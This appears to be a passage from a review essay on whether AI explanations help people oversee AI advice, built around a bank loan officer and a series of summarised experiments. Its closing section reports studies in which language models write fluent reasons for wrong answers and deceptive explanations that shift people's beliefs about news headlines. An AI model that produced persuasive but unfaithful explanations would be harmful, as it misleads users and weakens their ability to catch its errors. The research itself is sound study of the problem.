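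The experiment gives good reason to worry about people who trust an AI and hand it responsibility, but much less reason to think that explanations make them do so. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they could not assign trust, and someone who has just followed an AI's advice may report trusting it because she followed it. Seeing an explanation had only a weak correlation with harmful changes (0.105), equivalent to about 0.3 extra harmful changes per person over the 12 cars. If explanations had no effect, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The correlation between seeing an explanation and holding the AI responsible was about as weak (0.100).

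Some earlier experiments found a clearer increase in reliance on the AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported that explanations made people rely more on recommendations even when these were wrong. They also noted that most previous research had used AI systems much more accurate than the participants. In such studies, people score higher if they simply follow the AI more often, so it is easy to mistake compliance for understanding.

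In an image-classification experiment, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024, *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*) found that explanations considerably improved people's performance while they had the AI's help, and made them less uncertain. The explanations also made people more likely to give the AI's answer when it was wrong. The format of the explanation had little or no effect, and people showed no notable lasting benefit.

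People do not always need explanations to contribute something of their own. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the 2024 experiment in which examples were associated with lower self-reliance, the AI was right only 58% of the time. Every group was more accurate than the AI on average, including the people who saw no explanations, whose average was somewhere between 4.5 and 12.7 percentage points higher. The ranges for the groups with explanations overlapped heavily with this one. The averages do not show how many individuals did better than the AI, but people evidently rejected much of its bad advice without needing an explanation.

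### Wrong explanations of right advice

An AI can give a wrong explanation for a right recommendation. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of such explanations by using an AI whose answers were always right. In the experiment, 160 people identified the architectural style of buildings in photographs, choosing from three styles. After a short test, a quarter of the participants did the main task without help, a quarter saw the AI's answers, and the rest saw the answers with either right or wrong explanations. The wrong explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style. Finally, everyone classified six more buildings without the AI.

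| Group | Right answers in the main task | Right answers afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61% | 51% |
| AI answers only | 88% | 65% |
| AI answers with right explanations | 93% | 73% |
| AI answers with wrong explanations | 86% | 63% |

During the main task, people given wrong explanations did significantly worse than people given right ones. Since the AI was always right, every mistake meant rejecting a correct answer. Some people apparently did so because of the wrong explanations, even though they could look up the features of each style by clicking a button on the screen.

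The test without AI matters more for control, because people who can no longer do a task themselves can't easily overrule a machine that does it for them. On this test, the difference between people who had been given wrong explanations and those given right ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and people given wrong explanations did about as well as people who had AI help but no explanations. These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that wrong explanations caused a notable decline in people's ability to do the task alone. People given wrong explanations also did better than people who had never had AI help, perhaps because the AI's correct answers had served as feedback. Scores fell steeply for everyone who had used the AI once it was gone, mainly because it had been supplying many of the right answers.

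The clearest lasting harm was to people's reasoning. When participants described the three styles in their own words, those who had seen wrong explanations scored 55% for correctness, significantly lower than the 62% for those who had seen only the AI's answers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) objects that studies of wrong explanations have measured joint accuracy, which can change because people trust the AI less, even if they understand it just as well. This objection applies to the scores in the main task but hardly to the written descriptions, since participants had no advice to follow while writing them.

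In an earlier experiment with logic puzzles, Cabitza and colleagues (2024) also found that misleading explanations influenced people even though the AI's advice was accurate.

### Convincing explanations of wrong advice

The officer handling the disputed missed payments faces the opposite danger. The recommendation is wrong even though the attribution on her screen correctly shows how the model reached 31%.

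Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied this combination and the three others in *Imperfections of XAI*. They showed 12 bird photographs to each of 136 people, most of whom had some knowledge of birds. Participants named the species, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The AI was wrong about half the birds, and half the explanations did not fit the species it had named. For some people the explanation was three photographs of supposedly similar birds, and for others it was a sentence about the bird's features.

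When the AI was wrong and all three photographs showed the species it had named, experts kept only 29% of their correct first answers. They kept 57% when the photographs did not match the AI's answer. The mismatch hinted that the AI was wrong, while matching photographs made its wrong answer look well supported. Yet by the usual standard, the matching photographs were the better explanation because they agreed with the AI's output. When the explanations were sentences, experts kept slightly more of their correct first answers if the explanation matched the AI's answer.

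These percentages come from only 42 experts, each of whom saw three birds of each kind, and a case counted only if the first answer was right. No group received advice without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the matching photographs were worse than unexplained advice. Still, the results show that checking whether an explanation agrees with the model's output is not enough to protect users from the model's errors.

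Non-experts who read sentences identified about 6% of the birds alone and 46% with the AI, which was right about 50% of the time. The improvement is large, but it looks very much like copying, because people who recognise so few birds can hardly do anything else. Experts gained only about nine percentage points, yet they ended up more accurate than the AI.

### When checking is cheap

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022). Participants were asked to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much people could earn. All three affected overreliance, and explanations reduced it under some conditions.

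Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of working through a task against those of simply accepting the AI's answer. On this view, the officer who confirms a refusal without opening the file isn't necessarily lazy or dazzled by the model. She may have learned that checking seldom pays. A simple version of her choice is:

Expected gain from checking = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × value of correcting it

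Suppose she thinks one recommendation in 20 is wrong, expects to find half of the errors she looks for, and would spend an hour to prevent one wrong decision. Checking a file is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 minutes, or 1.5 minutes of her time. She will skip the check if she has to search the archive for five minutes, but she will probably look if a link beside the disputed entry takes her to the letter in one minute. An attribution that adds 30 seconds of reading without making errors easier to find makes checking less worthwhile.

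By the same calculation, a more accurate model would leave the bank with fewer errors overall but give officers less reason to look for those that remained. If only one recommendation in 100 were wrong, checking each one would be worth only 18 seconds, and even using the link would take too long.

Mazes are an unusually favourable setting because everything needed to check a proposed route is in the picture. A person can trace the route with a finger, and if it runs into a wall, it is wrong. A loan officer who reads "Missed payments: +11 points" can confirm that the application lists two missed payments, but she can't tell from this whether the payments were really missed, let alone whether the applicant will repay. The experiments therefore establish that explanations can reduce overreliance when checking is easy enough, but not that the explanations banks usually buy make it that easy.

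### Do explanations persuade, go unread or help people check?

Researchers have offered three main accounts of these results. They lead to different expectations:

| Account | If the advice is right | If the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations persuade | People accept it more often | People accept it more often |
| Explanations go unread | No change | No change |
| Explanations help people check | People accept it more often if the check confirms it | People reject it more often if the check exposes the error |

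The idea that explanations persuade people fits the experiments in which explanations drew people towards wrong answers, and the finding that experts gave way when three photographs agreed with the AI. It would also explain why explanations have only a small average effect on accuracy, since extra compliance helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. But an explanation's content matters as well as its presence. Wrong explanations were less persuasive than right ones in the architecture experiment, and in the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, bogus explanations even made people less likely to follow the AI. Explanations seem to persuade when they look consistent and people have no better evidence.

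The average effect may be close to zero, with no clear difference between types of explanation, simply because people don't read them. Participants did react differently to right and wrong explanations, which they could not have done if they had ignored the text, but those experiments made explanations hard to ignore. In the bird study, participants had to click a button to reveal the explanation before they could continue, and in the architecture study they had to wait a few seconds on every page. Nothing similar stops officers with a queue of files from skipping explanations. The maze experiments suggest that inattention depends partly on effort and reward, so the same person might read explanations on one screen and skip them on another.

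The third account, associated with *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is that explanations help when they let people verify the advice. According to the paper's subtitle, explanations rarely lead to better performance than either the person or the AI could achieve alone. This account fits the widest range of results, including those from the mazes and the experts who noticed that the photographs did not match the AI's answer. It would also explain the small average effect, because most explanations describe the model, while people need to know something about the case. Outcome feedback is a slower kind of verification. It cannot expose an error in the officer's current case, but she can learn from it which recommendations to doubt.

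The account is hard to disprove, because whenever an explanation fails to help, a defender can say that it didn't let people verify anything. The bird experts could compare the photographs with the bird in front of them, which seems like a way of checking, but they still abandoned most of their right answers when the photographs agreed with the AI. To test the account, researchers would have to decide beforehand which explanations allow verification, for example by measuring how often people with plenty of time can use them to detect a planted error.

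The accounts can also all apply to the same officer on the same day. She may skip the explanation for a routine approval, feel reassured by a neat attribution in a borderline case, and overturn a refusal after checking a linked letter. On present evidence, the verification account seems to best predict when explanations will help, while the persuasion account seems to best predict what happens when people read an explanation they cannot check. An experiment could distinguish the accounts by recording whether people open the explanation and by including both right and wrong advice, with some explanations that expose the errors and others that only look convincing.

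### Fifteen minutes in a laboratory, years in a job

Most of this evidence comes from short sessions, and little comes from real workplaces or from following the same people over several months. Participants spent about 14 minutes on the car-price study, 15 on the architecture study and 24 on the bird study. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of decisions made with AI, only six of which gave participants feedback on outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues warned in 2024 that experimental set-ups may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. In *AutoAnalysis*, they add that their estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill retention over time.

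The type of participant may also matter. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. A loan officer knows her field, answers to a manager and may meet the applicant, which could make her more careful than a crowdworker earning a few dollars. But she also has a caseload, and may stop noticing the explanations after reviewing many files.

Short experiments can't show which of these influences is stronger over time. Matschak and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see explanations might gradually stop actively checking the system and start delegating to it, as they come to see it as competent and responsible. They did not test this, and the opposite could happen if people learn from experience where the system fails. Finding out would require following the same users long enough to see whether they open fewer explanations, catch fewer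 errors or lose the ability to decide without help.

The feedback that seemed to help in experiments will not come from time on the job alone. An officer at the bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Suppose the model is wrong about one approval in ten and one refusal in ten. She will eventually learn which approved loans went bad, but she will almost never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid, so she will come to believe that the model approves too many loans. She may then become stricter with its approvals and trust its refusals completely, including the one with the letter in the file.

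## Arranging the decision so that the user keeps control

An officer who trusts every refusal will not open the file with the letter in it, however clear the explanation on her screen is. But the bank can choose when she sees the recommendation, whether she sees one at all, what she can change, and whether the applicant has a say. Each choice has a drawback, usually extra time, and each can fail without anyone at head office noticing.

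### Asking for the officer's judgment first

The simplest change is to hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own decision. Researchers call this a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts a habitual decision so that the person has to think about it. Medicine already used others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

In an early, often-cited test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI proposed swaps and explained them with estimates of flavour and carbohydrates, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some people saw the proposal at once. Others used forcing designs, which required them to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or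 click a button before seeing it.

| | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs undid a little under half of the harm its advice had done. Overall scores hardly differed, which implies that people with the forcing designs also made less use of good advice. By a rough calculation from the table, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, versus 72% for people who saw its advice at once. The experiment found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so a bank could reasonably choose the cheapest.

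That is probably advice on request, since an officer who doesn't need the advice loses no time. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for advice much less often when money depended on their answers. An officer might show similar restraint over a large loan, but if her manager counts files per hour, she has an incentive to ask for advice quickly. If she requests it within a second or two on almost every file, the bank is effectively back to automatic advice, with an extra click.

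Friction can annoy people, and annoyed officers may look for a way to switch it off. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they trusted and liked these designs only slightly less, and those differences were not significant. However, lower trust and liking correlated with coping better with the AI's errors.

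Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a short questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves of the sample find the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed effort more, and from 9% to 26% among the rest). Choosing the best replacement as well was harder, and only those who enjoyed effort more improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. This group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, so a bank that relied on complaints to judge the design could drop it even though the people complaining had benefited most.

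Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who worked on diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who used it from the start scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75% before seeing its opinion and 82% afterwards. The overall difference between the groups was not significant, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so the trial was a weak test of whether answering first protects doctors against bad advice.

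The trial's transcripts also suggested that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's analysis, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering those answers. Other systems could share this fault, and a second opinion is a poor check if it depends on the first. The loan model doesn't have this problem because it predicts 31% whatever the officer types.

Deciding first also does little to catch mistakes that the officer and the model share, so the bank should have her open the correspondence before she records a judgment. The bank should also check how long first judgments take, because an officer who enters "refuse" after three seconds is only entering something to get past the screen.

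*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further by having a person and an AI decide separately, with a tiebreaker to settle their disagreements. Compared with more than 50,000 human choices made with explained AI advice, this arrangement was more accurate except where people did no better than chance. At the bank, a second officer could break the tie. But the first officer would no longer make the final decision when she disagreed with the model, so the bank would gain accuracy partly by giving her less control. Nobody would review the cases where she and the model made the same mistake.

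### Keeping friction for the files that need it

An officer with 40 files waiting can't write a careful first judgment on each. Suppose this step takes two minutes per file and makes her 16 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, as in the meal experiment. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, she spends just over four hours on the step, across 125 files, for each mistake prevented. If the bank uses the step only for a group of files in which one recommendation in five is wrong, that falls to about an hour, across 31 files. Both estimates leave out any good advice she rejects as a result.

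The bank therefore needs a way to pick the files. It could reasonably pick refusals that depend on a single entry, files with predictions just above the 20% limit, and files with unread correspondence. The refused car loan would meet two of these criteria.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could give a final answer. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation did not make people better at using good advice. Officers are unlikely to rate their trust on every file, but the bank could add a pause after, say, 30 confirmations in a row.

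Even a selective pause can be too disruptive. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that excessive disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance and trust. If branches are allowed to switch the step off, the bank should record when they do. If they switch it off mainly on the busiest days, the bank has not given officers enough time for the step, and officers probably need it on those days.

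### Evidence for each option in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a more radical change called evaluative AI, which does not have to recommend anything. The software helps users rule out unlikely options, then gives evidence for and against any option they want to examine. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes user control as high with this approach and limited with recommendations. That describes the design, though, and experiments have had mixed results.

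Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version around the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact x supports a hypothesis h:

weight = ln [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 20% of borrowers who defaulted had missed two payments in the previous year, compared with 10% of those who repaid. Missing two payments then has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69, for "will default" and −0.69 for "will repay". With only two hypotheses, evidence for one is always evidence against the other, so showing both weights adds no information. A third hypothesis, such as "will pay late but in full", would give the officer more to compare.

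In the experiment by Le and colleagues, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for each of the three prices but no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the prediction only | Evidence for every price |
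|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

All three groups took about 18 minutes. Compared with people given an ordinary recommendation, those given evidence for every price agreed with wrong predictions less often, by about 21 percentage points, but disagreed with right ones more often, by about 7. This is worthwhile when the model is wrong half the time. If the model were right more than about 76% of the time, however, people behaving the same way would get fewer answers right, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price. A bank with a more accurate model should therefore use this arrangement only for doubtful files.

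Evidence can also mislead. All the evidence for one house supported a medium price, and in a follow-up experiment everyone who saw the evidence for every price chose medium, but the actual price was high. The false record in the loan file would mislead people in the same way unless the letter appeared beside it.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI when 375 people estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. He used the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect estimates and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The average was 0.17 with plain recommendations, 0.20 without AI and 0.23 with evaluative AI, although the differences among the five groups were not significant. Participants with evaluative AI had to click to see the evidence, and only 57 of 91 looked at both sides every time. The results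 may have been worse than in the house-price experiment partly because this task had only two possible answers.

Accuracy can also hide a change in how people decide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell cases apart (d′) from the amount of evidence the person requires (c):

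d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that someone accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In lending, suppose one officer refuses 70% of the applicants who would default and 30% of those who would repay. Her d′ is 1.05 and her c is 0. A second officer refuses 84% of those who would default and 48% of those who would repay. Her d′ is almost the same, 1.04, but her c is −0.47 because she needs less evidence to refuse. If half the applicants would default, the first officer is right 70% of the time and the second 68%, but the second refuses many more applicants who would repay.

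In the experiment, all groups were about equally accurate, but the groups that saw recommendations required less evidence than people without AI. The drop was 0.19 with a plain recommendation and 0.34 when the AI added an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant drop, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, versus 28.9 with plain recommendations. Requiring less evidence isn't always a fault, and people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme (c = 1.16). For a bank, however, this shift could change who bears the cost of its errors.

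In an emergency, evidence alone may not be enough to improve decisions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 medical professionals judge whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high with an AI summary and a recommendation as with no AI. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement. The two kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other, so how much the recommendation contributed is uncertain.

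The recommendation appeared only at the end, after many participants had already chosen an answer. In 134 of 408 decisions, they had moved on before it appeared. Correct recommendations led to 15 changes from a wrong answer to a right one, while incorrect recommendations preceded only two changes to a wrong answer. The late advice seems to have worked as a check on judgments people had already formed. Some participants worried, though, that ignoring it could have legal consequences. An officer may have the same worry if the bank records her overrides but never asks about her confirmations.

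A less demanding alternative is to ask the user a question. *Ensuring human agency* (Schmitt, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that output can support performance, agency and learning when it prompts reflection without prescribing an action. The loan screen might show the question "Does any document dispute the missed payments?" *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some indirect support. "Top-2" assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers.

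### What the officer can adjust

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed experimentally in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Being allowed to make even slight changes was enough, and allowing larger ones made little difference.

This is convenient for a bank that wants officers to use its model, but it also makes token control tempting. Suppose officers may move any predicted risk by up to five points. The applicant's 31% could fall only to 26%, still above the limit of 20%, so the officer could record her doubt but not change the decision. Only predictions between about 15% and 25% could cross the limit. If one file in eight is in that range, officers cannot change the decision on the other seven, though they might still feel more in control of all eight. The bank can detect this by counting how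 many adjustments change a decision.

Letting the officer correct an input gives her more control. Corrections need evidence, but she should be free to try out changes without it. The bank could give her a practice copy of each file in which she can change anything and see the new prediction. The real file would stay the same until she attaches a document to support the correction.

A practice copy would suit the people Adenuga and Dodge call tinkerers, who learn by trying things out. They suggest that tinkerers benefit most when explanations come with controls that let them make a change and see its effect. Other people learn better from a set procedure, so a short checklist may be more useful to them. Adenuga and Dodge also expect users' agency to rise with the first few controls, then level off or fall as more controls overwhelm them. This is a thought experiment without data, but it is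 a good reason to start with the controls that affect the decision most. In their example of a program that summarises documents, choosing the sources matters more than deleting single words.

Some recent tools let users control only the explanation. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) describes an interface that lets people switch between LIME, SHAP and two other methods, choose text, tables or charts, and select a view for one of five audiences. Seven people tried it in interviews and were mostly positive. The demonstration used measurements of iris flowers, so nobody had a real decision to control. At the bank, an officer who had already made up her mind could switch between methods until one supported her decision. The log might then show many switches but almost no changed decisions.

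Officers could also adjust the model itself, for instance by reducing the weight of missed payments. But one officer's change would then affect applicants she never meets, so it is better to let officers propose changes and have the model's developers test them on old files. If the developers never adopt or answer a proposal, the officers have no influence over the model.

### What the applicant can do

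So far the applicant has no control. He could correct the record, contest the decision or change his circumstances, and the bank should offer these in that order, because a correction may make the other two unnecessary. The planned letter, which lists the entries that most affected the refusal, should also name the source of each. If he sees "two missed payments, reported by your other lender", he knows which document to send, and the bank can run the model again.

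Contesting is for disputes that go beyond a false entry, such as an applicant's argument that eight months in a job is a long time in his trade. Mansi and Riedl's map of earlier papers connects contesting with information from outside the model, such as average interest rates at other banks, and with information about the model's assumptions, such as the region its training data came from. At most two of the papers covered either kind. The map doesn't test whether such information helps people contest more successfully.

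Someone other than the original officer should review the case and have the authority to change the outcome. Without such a reviewer, an appeal form has no effect on the outcome and may be worse than no form, because the applicant could spend time on it instead of complaining to a regulator.

A low number of disputes doesn't prove that the files are accurate. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, 30 dispute an entry and 20 get the refusal overturned. Staff then check 200 of the refusals at random and find 10 that depended on a false entry. That suggests about 50 such refusals among all 1,000, so the dispute process has helped only about two in five of the people who needed it. A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate (the true total could plausibly be from about 25 to 90), but the bank would learn far more from it than from counting complaints.

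When the bank tells the applicant what would change the decision, it chooses which true counterfactual he reads, and it may choose one that suits itself. Suppose he still owes €15,000 on his existing loans at 7% interest. The bank could tell him that reducing his repayments to €300 a month would lead to approval, even though the letter alone would be enough, and then offer to combine his loans into a new five-year loan at the same rate. His repayments would fall to just under €300 a month, but he would pay the bank about €2,800 in interest, compared with about €900 in interest if he kept paying €820 a month on his existing loans.

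The bank's interests can conflict with the applicant's, although both may benefit if he reduces his debt. The bank should therefore offer him several options, list the cheapest for him first and state the total cost of each. At least one should not involve buying anything from the bank. The bank should also say how long the advice is valid, because the model may change while he is paying off a loan. Something is wrong if people follow the advice and the bank refuses them again, or if most of them end up with one of its products.

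### Choosing an arrangement for each file

Time pressure limits what the bank can ask of an officer, and it may also make her errors worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that AI advice led to automation-bias errors in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to bring the pathologists' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. This result is tentative because there were few such cases.

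The bank also cannot rely on experience alone to protect its officers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

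High stakes don't reliably make people careful either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake tended to abandon more of their right answers when the AI was wrong, though the difference was not significant. People who took longer kept more right answers but also rejected more good advice. Extra time therefore helps most when the officer can use it to check something that would reveal an error, such as a document she can open.

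The table applies these findings to the loan officer. No experiment has tested the combinations, so the bank should treat them as starting points:

| File | Time pressure | Officer's expertise | Stakes | Can she verify the advice? | Arrangement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small routine loan | High | Any | Low | Hardly | Recommendation with a working override; a random few files without advice | Her decisions differ sharply on the files without advice |
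| Refusal that depends on a disputed entry | Moderate | Any | High | Yes, by opening a document | Read the document, record a judgment, then see the recommendation | First judgments take seconds, or the document stays closed |
| Large loan near the 20% limit | Low | High | High | Partly | Evidence for and against each option, with no recommendation at first | She opens only one side of the evidence |
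| Ordinary loan, new officer | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Partly | Own judgment first, then advice; a senior colleague settles disagreements | Her first judgments do not improve |
| Urgent application | High | High | High | Not in the time available | Summary of the file, late recommendation, and the right to postpone | She never postpones |
| Any refusal, after the decision | Low for the bank | Reviewer new to the case | High for the applicant | Often, with the applicant's help | Correction first, then review, then advice on what would change the outcome | Random checks find many errors that nobody disputed |

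## Explanations written by language models

The arrangements for the loan officer assume that the recommendation and the reasons come from separate tools. A statistical model calculates 31%, SHAP or a template makes the calculation readable, and the officer can compare both with the letter in the file. A single language model, which generates text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training, can instead process the whole file, including the letter, recommend a decision and write the reasons in good prose.

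Suppose the officer reads: "The applicant missed two payments in the past year. A letter from the other lender attributes one of them to a technical fault, but the second remains unexplained." This explanation has the qualities users value, since it is concrete, coherent and relevant, but it is wrong because the letter covers both payments. A feature attribution such as "+11 points" couldn't contain this mistake, because it doesn't describe any letter. The officer also has less reason to open the letter, because the explanation appears to summarize it.

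### Why an answer is right and how the model reached it

A language model produces its reasons by the same kind of process as its recommendation. If the recommendation comes first, the reasons are a continuation of it, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish explaining why an answer is right, which language models usually do, from explaining how the model arrived at it.

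Users often mistake a language model's explanation for an account of how it reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, nine thought its responses at least partly showed how it had reached its answers, for instance because they listed steps or cited sources. Three strongly disagreed, including one who said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

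A model can easily produce reasons for either side, as the researchers' own materials show. For a later experiment, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to a question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a plausible paragraph each time, much like the ones it wrote when they asked only the question.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In that experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented AI system called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right. They didn't tell participants that Theta was wrong on four of the eight. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

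| What came with the answer | Followed Theta when it was right | Followed Theta when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources alone helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. A calculation from these figures shows that people would get more answers right with both explanations and sources than with sources alone if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time. Real systems are usually more accurate than that. A bank that looked only at how many answers its officers got right would therefore add explanations, even though the officers would then catch fewer of the system's errors.

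When Theta gave no sources, people rated the quality of its justifications at 5.5 out of 7 on average, whether its answers were right or wrong. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer with no explanation or sources, but only 28% did after an answer with an explanation. For the loan officer, this drop may matter more than the small rise in agreement, because she would find the error by asking another question.

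Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the answers right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. Even among those who clicked, nearly two-thirds followed the wrong answer, although the links mostly led to accurate pages.

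Other research suggests that adding links is not enough. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support an answer. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), sources raised trust more than anything else on factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored them on subjective ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in a model's answer with evidence from research papers. Among 26 people, the interface lowered stated trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

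Contradictions in explanations can also alert users to wrong answers. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, people usually accepted an answer even when the text below it contained evidence that it was wrong. A model that writes more polished text may still give wrong answers, but without the contradictions that could alert users to them.

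### Reasons for false verdicts

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of the reasons given for it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, they asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. About half the verdicts were wrong. For 289 people, the verdict was only "true" or "false". The other 300 also saw reasons, which GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, had written by completing sentences such as "This is false because...".

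Wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Most of the harm therefore came from the verdicts, but the reasons increased each effect by more than 40%.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This result is less certain, partly because they had not planned the comparison. Another reason is that they measured how much beliefs changed, and someone who already doubts a false headline can become only slightly more doubtful when an honest explanation agrees.

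Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the study, that people who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were more likely to believe false headlines backed by deceptive explanations. However, people believed false headlines less when the reasons given, even if true, would not have proved the verdict.

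The earlier version also covered trivia. In one example, it labels the explanation that an aircraft's black box is bright orange as deceptive, and the explanation that it is matte black as honest. Flight recorders are in fact orange. This may be just a slip in an illustration, and it does not affect the results on headlines, but it shows how easily people who are checking for errors can miss one in a plausible sentence.

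### Showing users the model's reasoning

Many recent models generate a reasoning trace, or intermediate text, before the final answer. Showing users this trace might seem more honest than giving them an explanation written afterwards. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the two approaches using difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1 were correct, knowing that every correct judgment earned 25 cents. Four of the answers were wrong.

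Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw either the trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them see how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
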